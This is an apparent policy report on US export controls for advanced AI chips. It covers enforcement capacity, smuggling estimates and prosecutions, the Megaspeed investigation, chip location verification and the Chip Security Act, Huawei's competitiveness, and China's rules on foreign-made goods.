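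BIS can also run end-use checks, in which an American official visits a buyer before BIS grants a license, or after delivery to see whether the goods are there. American officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they need the host government's consent. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, BIS can penalize the local company if its government refuses. If the government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List.

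By comparing serial numbers, an inspector can confirm only that certain servers were in the building on the day of the visit, not who is using them remotely from Shanghai. To find that out, BIS depends on the operator's own records and on reports that approved companies, license holders and some suppliers have to file, which work best when the companies are honest.

Much of the rest comes from intelligence agencies, informants and criminal cases. Prosecutors can obtain messages and bank records that inspectors would not see, but usually only after the chips are gone.

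BIS has a small staff for this work, with fewer than 600 employees at the end of the Biden administration. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The 2026 budget would buy about 6,900 H100s at their original price of $34,000 each. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists BIS among the agencies that would receive "targeted investments", but Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts.

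About a dozen export control officers worked abroad in 2025. The think tank CNAS noted that year that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended more monitoring in countries where diversion is likely and BIS has no officer.

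### Estimates of smuggling

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies on press reports and on assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. The range is wide because nobody knows how much that is. The true total would be twice the reported one if the press uncovers half of all smuggling, but 20 times the reported one if it uncovers a twentieth.

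In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Sellers were asking up to $489,000 for a server with eight B200 chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The newspaper's estimate is a minimum for those three months, whereas CNAS tried to estimate smuggling over a whole year, including undiscovered deals, so comparing the two does not show whether smuggling was growing.

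Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to where its chips go. In late 2024 the company attributed about 22% of a quarter's revenue to Singapore, which led some commentators to suspect diversion on a huge scale. But that figure was based on where customers were billed, and Singapore's government replied that only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from goods physically delivered there.

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about particular shipments. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). At $489,000 for eight chips, that sum would buy about 41,000 chips. If the charges are right, one group moved several times CNAS's lowest estimate for all smugglers in 2024, although over a longer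 period, so that estimate now looks much too low.

### The main prosecutions

| Case | Alleged method | Size | Charges or pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | False statements to server suppliers about the final user; servers sent on to Malaysia | About $390 million | Three men charged with fraud |
| Florida, November 2025 | A front company; shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips, and attempts to send newer ones | Four people charged |
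| Texas, December 2025 | False paperwork and new labels on H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | One company and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| New York, March 2026 | Sales to a Southeast Asian company that passed the servers on | $2.5 billion | Three people charged |

The New York defendants include a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker that is not a defendant. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of non-working replicas so that inspectors would find a full warehouse after the real servers had left for China. If that is true, the physical inspection failed in its basic purpose of checking that the real servers were still there.

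These cases show that the Justice Department can reach people in the United States and companies with business there. They are weaker evidence that it can reach intermediaries who stay abroad, because that requires help from other governments.

Political decisions can also make a prosecution harder to justify. In December 2025, officials announced the Texas case, which partly concerned H200 chips. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Selling them there without a license remained a crime, but the government could no longer argue as easily that the chip was too dangerous for any Chinese buyer.

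### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. American investigators suspect it of diverting top chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The accusations against Megaspeed raise different legal questions, though public debate often treats them all as smuggling. Sending chips to China without permission would clearly break American rules. Critics also accuse the company of renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful before November 2026. And if Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, Megaspeed would have needed a license to receive the chips, wherever it kept them.

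Nvidia at first defended its customer, Megaspeed. In October 2025, after The New York Times reported on the American investigation, Nvidia said it had visited several Megaspeed sites and had no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products.

Huang was less reassuring under oath. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and he blamed a complicated supply chain. He said Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had never knowingly diverted anything. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates. The Justice Department is also investigating.

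Huang also testified that Nvidia stopped trusting Megaspeed after a site visit, The Korea Times reported. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center installs them, but Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff open some of the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Nvidia publicly vouched for Megaspeed that same year, which is consistent with his testimony if it did so before he became suspicious.

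What a supplier knew also matters legally, because many of the controls depend on it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company about Megaspeed. Teter's testimony, given the day before Huang's, contradicted it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

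Senators spent much of the hearing on Huang's affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom press reports link to Chinese intelligence. He said that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had given her no sensitive information. Beijing calls the espionage allegations baseless. The affair matters for enforcement mainly as a conflict of interest, because Nvidia was supposed to be checking Megaspeed and Huang had told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about the relationship. Nvidia announced larger export-control programs on November 30, three days before the hearing (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

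The public record so far shows that Megaspeed bought a great deal of hardware and obstructed at least one inspection, but not that it sent the hardware to China. The Straits Times has carried a report of restricted Nvidia chips at firms in China linked to Alice Huang. That would be strong evidence that someone smuggled chips, but investigators would still have to trace them to Megaspeed. More than a year after its suspicions became public, the US government has not announced charges against the company.

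### What host governments have done

Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed under Singaporean law. In the 2025 server case, they acted after an anonymous tip and charged the three men with lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors do not need American export law to prove that charge, since deceiving a seller is fraud in Singapore whatever the reason. But the suppliers asked about the final user largely because American law required them to. A local fraud law can therefore help enforce American controls.

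Speaking about the new American rule in November 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, repeated Singapore's disapproval of companies that break other countries' laws. She added that if they "also violate our laws", Singapore would investigate them and hold them to account (Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). On that view, a company that breaks only American rules may face disapproval in Singapore but not prosecution.

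Teo also spoke to the US deputy secretary of state about "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, so Singapore has an interest in looking like a reliable place for chips. Its investigations can still be sincere, since Singapore depends on trade and has prosecuted fraud for its own reasons for decades.

Singapore's home affairs ministry said in November that it had received only limited American help with the Megaspeed investigation, which is surprising if Washington considers the case a serious threat. Without that help, Singaporean police cannot easily find out what an American supplier was told, or whether a serial number has turned up in China. American agencies may have reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting their sources or their own prosecution. Still, BIS threatens in its November rule to punish governments that tolerate evasion, and it would be hard to justify punishing one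 that had asked for evidence and not received it.

Malaysia went further than Singapore by applying its own trade controls to American chips. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that companies need a permit to export, transship or send through Malaysia any high-performance AI chip of American origin. It used a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act, a 2010 law originally aimed at weapons proliferation. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry said the permit requirement would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its regular control list.

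The Malaysian rule defines the goods by their American origin, so it looks more like adoption of American policy than Singapore's fraud charges do. But it applies only when chips leave or pass through the country. A Malaysian data center that keeps its servers and rents them to a Chinese company does not need the permit, although since November 2026 it may need an American license. Malaysia has adopted the part of American policy that stops illicit trade through its ports, but not the restrictions that would make its data centers lose customers.

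The timing suggests that Malaysia acted partly to keep its access to chips. Washington had been pressing it to track Nvidia chips since at least March 2025, and Trump had threatened it with a 25% tariff a week before the announcement. In *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (CNA, 2026), experts said the latest restrictions could damage the region's reputation and AI plans, but could also offer a chance to toughen oversight.

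If access was the aim, the policy has not worked well yet. BIS imposed its license requirement on both countries in November 2026, after Malaysia had introduced its permits and Singapore had brought charges. According to a Semafor report that Stan cites, Lutnick repeatedly put off adding Singapore and went ahead only after his department was criticized. Singapore's treatment may therefore have depended more on a scandal in Washington than on its own record. Governments will probably still cooperate, because refusing could leave them worse off, but they have little reason to do more than Washington asks.

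### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification could make enforcement less dependent on visits and paperwork. The diffusion rule had suggested timing a signal between the chip and a trusted server. The exchange could work as follows:

1. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
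3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures the time that has passed.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance, at 100 kilometers per millisecond for a signal in optical fiber.

If a chip said to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometers of the server, assuming the signal travels through ordinary fiber. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, to allow for a faster connection, raises the limit to 300 kilometers. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at that speed.

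A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is by adding delay, but cannot remove delay to make it seem nearer. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, whose signals are weak indoors and easy to imitate. But a slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If a chip in Bangkok has a poor connection and takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, the reply shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometers of Singapore, a range that includes much of China. A second server in Bangkok would solve the problem. Chips near the Chinese border would need servers even closer to them.

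The chip's secret key is the weak point, because if someone extracts it, another device near the server can answer while the real chip runs in China. A chip may also stop replying because it has been stolen, has broken, or is still in a box. BIS would then have a reason to investigate but would not know what had happened. It would still need an officer or a cooperative host government to check in person.

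Some of the technology for tracking exported chips already exists. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of it is built into Nvidia's chips, and The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* adds that Google uses similar systems for its own chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. The software mainly tracks performance, but the delay between servers also roughly indicates where a chip is, according to Szkutak (2025) in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*. The tool is optional, and smugglers presumably would not use it.

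### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

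*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which lets the Commerce Department choose between software, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The bill therefore does not necessarily put a tracker in every chip. The department would have one year to require a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted a chip, as far as is practicable, and to write a rule requiring reports to BIS when verification fails or someone tampers with a chip.

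Stronger measures could take much longer. The department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them, and it could decide not to. If the bill became law this month, BIS might not require them until December 2030. Rehman also objects that audits described only as "periodic" may give a dishonest company time to prepare, and argues for surprise inspections like those used for nuclear material. The replica servers in the New York case support that argument.

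As of December 5, 2026, the bill is not law. Congressional leaders want to attach chip measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed such measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to add three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, because lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the package in November.

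### Objections from manufacturers and buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, said that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about the measures, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his account, which rests on conversations rather than documents. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

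Telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China takes a few well-placed servers and ordinary network equipment, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is weak if that is the only aim. The claim is stronger if the system has to withstand a skilled attacker who owns the chip and can take it apart.

Manufacturers also fear that a security feature could become a weakness. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would be a "gift" to hackers (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a serious objection to a mechanism that can turn chips off, since a hacker or hostile official in control of it could shut down a hospital's servers. The objection applies less to a mechanism that only answers a signal. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an operating license, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. Buyers who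 accept location checks now could reasonably wonder whether remote control will follow.

China has already objected to American proposals for tracking functions in exported chips, summoning Nvidia over them a week before the company's statement. Buyers in friendly countries also have reason to be cautious. A government that runs its tax records or military planning on American chips may not want a foreign company to know where they all are.

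Supporters say buyers would benefit. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could let more partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". Three American companies similarly predicted faster approvals and higher sales to Congress in June 2026, but they develop location technology and said they would profit. The benefit to a Malaysian buyer is still only a possibility, but BIS could make it real by dropping the license requirement for chips whose location is regularly verified.

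Even then, BIS would not know who was using the chips. A server in Johor that a Shanghai company rents through a Singaporean reseller would pass every location check, because it is where it should be. To enforce the new limit on Chinese customers, BIS would still have to rely on operators to identify their customers truthfully and on host governments to help when operators lie.

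## Do the controls push countries toward Chinese technology?

There is little sign yet that the controls are pushing countries toward Chinese AI chips. As of September 2026, no foreign government had openly chosen Huawei's processors over American ones, although Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei and Egypt had received an offer. Huawei makes too few chips to equip the largest foreign projects, but it could equip some small ones. Countries can reduce their dependence on the United States without buying Chinese chips, for example by running Chinese AI models on American hardware.

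### The objection and its conditions

Critics say that export controls can destroy the leverage they depend on. If BIS makes American chips scarce or attaches unwelcome conditions, some buyers will turn to a Chinese supplier. Those buyers then have less reason to follow American rules, and their orders help the supplier improve its products. This gives later buyers a better alternative, so American threats are less effective against them too.

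This can happen only if several things are true:

- Chinese chips are good enough for the buyer's purpose.
- Chinese companies have chips left over after serving their own market.
- Moving to a new system costs less than accepting the American conditions.
- The United States doesn't punish the switch, or the buyer can bear the punishment.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling more chips, has often made the critics' case. In June 2025 he warned that Huawei would benefit from continued restrictions, while maintaining that Nvidia was a generation ahead (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says Huawei will take advantage*). Brookings makes a related argument about sales to China. If American chips were only slightly better than Huawei's, the many Huawei devices already in use abroad would encourage other countries to build entire AI systems around the company.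 Brookings recommends selling China fairly capable chips to weaken the incentive to develop better ones. But it accepts that the United States will remain a preferred supplier as long as its chips are clearly ahead, so the argument depends on how fast the gap is closing.

### Are Huawei's chips good enough?

Huawei's main new chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI puts its speed at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about a seventh of that of Nvidia's B300. Its TPP is 2,000 × 4, or 8,000, roughly half that of the H100 that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

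Tom's Hardware rates one version of the chip higher, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The two assessments may differ because the chip's speed relative to the H100 depends on how many bits each number uses. The H100 has no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic, so its best rate is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An Ascend 950 can match that rate when a model works well with 4-bit numbers, but it runs at half the H100's speed when the model needs 8 bits.

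Price also narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, often limits how fast a finished model can produce answers, so the Huawei chip may be reasonable value for a ministry that wants to run a chatbot. It is a much poorer choice for training a large model.

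Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 processors, but Tom's Hardware reports that it uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, although Huawei has not published some of the measurements needed to judge its newest design.

Software also makes switching harder. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei would probably give a foreign government less help than it gave DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies. But a new national data center has no old software to convert, and running a published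 model is easier than training one.

These costs could fall. American controls have pushed Chinese developers to use Ascend chips, and the problems they find help Huawei improve CANN. Epoch AI considers this process still at an early stage. The hardware gap is expected to widen first, and in 2027 Nvidia's best chip is expected to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's.

### Does China have chips to spare?

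Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Even at the end of the estimate's range most favorable to Huawei, it would make only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It calculates that even in an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

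The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in December 2025 with assumptions that favored Huawei. It estimated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would be only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected China's largest chip foundry, SMIC, to stop being Huawei's bottleneck by the end of the year, and a similar advance in memory would raise Huawei's output. But output would have to rise many times over to change the conclusion.

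China's own demand takes most of what Huawei can make. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that all Chinese suppliers combined would cover only about half of China's market for advanced AI chips in 2026. Chinese companies still rent, import and smuggle Nvidia chips, which they would have less reason to do if Huawei had a surplus.

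Huawei could still export for political reasons or to build a reputation. If it sent a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, those chips would be equivalent to 88,000 H100s, fewer than the roughly 133,000 that the Commerce Department approved for the Emirati company G42 in a single decision in November 2025. Huawei therefore cannot replace American supply for the Gulf's largest projects, but it could supply a government that wants 2,000 chips, which is little more than a thousandth of its annual production.

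Nvidia remains strong outside China. Its share of over 66% of AI computing capacity worldwide implies a share of roughly 62% to 73% outside China, depending on how much of China's capacity runs on its chips. Most of the rest runs on chips from other American designers, so a buyer who leaves Nvidia usually moves to one of them.

### Offers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and elsewhere

In August 2026, a tender document showed that Huawei had bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) lists 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training and another 600, some possibly older, for running models. Together they would have at most 16 million TPP, about as much as 270 B300s. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that, although the order was small, the State Department responded by starting to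 assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

In September, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center that would use Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). The data center is far larger than Huawei's proposal and may be a separate project, so Huawei could still win the smaller one. Egypt's experience suggests that a credible Chinese offer can help even a country that prefers American chips, because it gives Washington a reason to offer better terms.

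Malaysia may come closer to switching. Bloomberg reported in September that the government was seriously considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. Nothing had been signed, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites one person familiar with the discussions as saying the government would treat the choice as purely commercial. The 910C depends on Huawei's shrinking supply of foreign memory, so Malaysia might have trouble buying more later.

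| Market | What Huawei offered or planned | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centers | Bid in August 2026; Egypt announced a larger Nvidia-based center in September |
| Malaysia | Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project | Under serious consideration in September 2026 |
| South Korea | First sales of its AI chips | Launch planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
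| Latin America | Ascend chips in the region | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| Cloud customers outside China | Rented clusters of Ascend 950 chips | On sale since November 30, 2026 |

*Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) describes the plans for South Korea, and *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) describes those for Latin America. The rental service is Huawei's newest offer. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei promises a cluster can keep training for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Renting lets a customer try the chips without building a data center around them, so a wrong choice costs less.

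Chinese technology companies already do business in the Gulf, but mostly in other fields. Lee counts dozens of agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many of them for surveillance and "smart city" systems. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture. Huawei tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia without success before it bid in Egypt, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026).

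These cases only partly fit the critics' theory. If American restrictions were the main reason for buying from Huawei, interest should be greatest where the restrictions are strictest. The Gulf states have needed licenses since 2023, yet they have committed to American chips, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get them. Malaysian buyers could in practice import Nvidia chips without a license when their government began to favor Huawei. The project's stated aim was greater control over national data, which a Malaysian official might want regardless of BIS's rules. Fear of future American controls may have contributed, since Washington had been pressing Malaysia about chip smuggling for more than a year.

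### The price of switching

BIS has warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere may break American law. The Ascend 950's TPP of 8,000 is above the control threshold of 4,800, so the warning appears to cover the new chip as well as the ones BIS named. It may also apply to customers who rent the chip through Huawei's cloud, since they would still be using it.

No government has openly defied the warning, so nobody knows how severely Washington would punish one that did. Punishing Malaysia's government would be awkward because Malaysia packages and tests chips for American companies. BIS could more easily delay the licenses that other Malaysian buyers have needed since November 2026.

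The November rule gives countries a reason to buy from Huawei and a reason not to. A Malaysian-owned data center now has to wait for permission to buy Nvidia chips, which makes Huawei more attractive. But choosing Huawei for one project could now endanger the supply of Nvidia chips for every other project in the country. For a country with many planned data centers, that risk probably matters more than the wait. It matters less to a government that wants one modest system and has no large cloud industry to protect.

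### Drift without a Chinese supplier

Harithas, writing about the diffusion rule for the think tank CSIS, makes a better case against the controls because it doesn't depend on Huawei. Harithas accepts that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and expects countries in the rule's middle tier to try first to join the top tier. If they failed, some might together build a "Third Way", a set of AI technologies less advanced than America's but good enough to give them some independence. The danger to the United States would be that these countries slowly moved out of its control without an open break.

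Much of this argument is about resentment. Supporters of the diffusion rule pointed out that few middle-tier countries were likely to build frontier models anyway. Harithas replies that telling a country it will probably lose is very different from telling it that it is not allowed to compete. Governments that had accepted American controls on China might also start to wonder when Washington would use the same powers against them.

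Because BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, events have not really tested this prediction. Many governments are trying to become more self-reliant in AI, but they still buy most of the important hardware from American companies:

- **Europe.** JUPITER, a German machine that is among Europe's fastest supercomputers, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. Its planners also wanted to use Rhea1, a general-purpose processor designed in France, but TSMC makes that chip in Taiwan. In 2025 the European Union announced plans for several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, a quantity no European designer could supply.
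- **India.** By late 2025, a government program offered startups and researchers subsidized access to more than 38,000 AI processors, mostly Nvidia's. The minister in charge had said that an Indian-designed equivalent would take three to five years.
- **South Korea.** The startups FuriosaAI and Rebellions design chips for running AI models, and Korean companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Even so, Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean companies.

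These programs give governments more control over who owns a data center, where it is and who may use it. They can protect a country from an American cloud company that raises prices or closes an account. But the country still has to replace its chips every few years, and for that it needs American suppliers and sometimes American permission.

Designing its own chips would not necessarily free a country from BIS's jurisdiction either. Most advanced chip designers use American software, and TSMC and Samsung use American machines. If a European AI chip is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090, the foreign direct product rule probably brings it under American jurisdiction, even if a European company sells it to a European customer. BIS does not currently require a license for most such sales, but it could later. To escape completely, a country would need non-American chips, design software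 and factory equipment, and China has spent years and enormous sums trying to develop its own.

Harithas may still be right over a longer period. Each national program trains engineers and gives a local designer its first customers, and a country that needs only modest computing power can make do with chips well behind the best. But the controls are only one reason for these programs. Governments also want jobs, local-language AI and protection for sensitive data.

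### Chinese models on American chips

A country can adopt Chinese AI without buying Chinese hardware. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a hospital in Thailand can download a model and run it on Nvidia chips. Changing models is much cheaper than changing hardware, since the hospital can keep its servers.

Harithas warned that the diffusion rule could push middle-tier countries toward open models as an "escape hatch", because it exempted them from its control on model weights. That would help China, the most prolific developer of open models, become the leader of a rival AI system. This incentive disappeared when BIS repealed the control, but countries still have other reasons to use open models. A downloaded model can't be withdrawn, and its users don't have to send confidential data to a company abroad.

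The November 2026 rule doesn't appear to discourage this use. It counts computing power that a data center provides to customers headquartered in China, and a Thai hospital is a Thai customer whichever model it runs. If the hospital instead paid a Chinese company for access to a model, and that company rented chips in Thailand to run it, those chips would count toward the limit of 12 million TPP. The rule therefore gives customers a small extra reason to run Chinese models themselves.

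Widespread use of these models may even help American control over chips at first, because running them takes computing power, and most of the computing power for sale outside China comes from American chips. But the United States loses influence over the models. It cannot cut off access to them, and American companies have more trouble selling complete packages of chips, cloud services and models under the government's AI export program.

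Chinese models could eventually make it easier to switch to Chinese hardware too. If Chinese developers optimize their models for Huawei's Ascend chips at release, foreign users would have less software work to do before buying from Huawei. But Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, so most users abroad have little reason to switch.

### China's rules on foreign-made goods

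China has a much stronger position in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). That position made its October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods, which copied American methods, more forceful.

Suppose a Japanese factory makes a magnet worth $1,000 that contains $1 of controlled Chinese rare earths. Under Announcement No. 61 of China's commerce ministry, the factory would have needed a Chinese license to sell the magnet to a company in Germany, because the Chinese content was 0.1% of its value. A magnet with no Chinese material could also have needed a license if the factory used Chinese technology to make it.

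| Purpose | American rule | Chinese rule of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach goods with domestic content | Usually above 25% of the value | 0.1% of the value or more, for listed goods |
| Reach goods made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Reach subsidiaries of listed companies | At least 50% ownership (BIS's affiliates rule) | At least 50% ownership |
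| Control certain uses | License if the supplier knows of a forbidden use | License if the exporter knows that goods will support rare-earth production abroad |

Jones Day (2025) also compares the Chinese provision on subsidiaries with BIS's affiliates rule. The companion measure in the last row covered exports for activities such as making magnets and recycling rare earths, according to CIRS Group. China planned to deny licenses for foreign military users and to decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. China could therefore have asked a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea what its products were for, much as BIS does.

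The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them under its trade truce with the United States. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension would have ended, China extended it to January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China has also suspended, until January 27, a separate restriction on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as 王 (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. Licensing rules from April 2025 for seven other rare earths remain in force.

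Announcement No. 61 never applied to foreign-made goods, so it is unclear whether foreign companies would have obeyed it. A manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers would have found it very hard to check for 0.1% Chinese content. But the threat, unlike Huawei's chip exports, had an effect on American rules. Under the same truce, the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies. Third countries had no part in that bargain, although both sets of rules covered their companies. If China lets the suspension end in January, a manufacturer in Malaysia could need a license from Beijing for its magnets and one from Washington for its AI servers.

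## Why did the United States act alone, and can its rules become agreements?

The United States acted alone on AI chips mainly because American companies design nearly all the chips that other countries want, which let BIS set the terms of sale without another government's help. It could not do the same for the machines that make chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies build many of them, so Washington negotiated those controls. The chip rules could still become agreements, but the United States would have to accept obligations of its own, and the current rules contain hardly any.

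### Control of a hub

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can pressure foreign companies with no presence in its territory. International business tends to concentrate in a few hubs because a large network is cheaper to run and more useful to its members. Most of the world's banks, for example, arrange transfers through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. A state with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and may also be able to cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

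To collect information through a network hub or exclude others from it, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. The United States could collect foreign data from American internet companies, but it had no legal means of making them exclude foreign users. The EU had authority over SWIFT but could use it only when its members agreed unanimously, and it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office.

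For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule supplies the authority, BIS is the agency, and licenses work as a chokepoint. Suppliers must also report shipments to American companies in the five countries, which gives BIS a little of the panopticon's information. But a chip is a product, so a data center that loses its supplier keeps the chips it already has, while a bank that loses SWIFT, a service, has trouble sending payments the next day.

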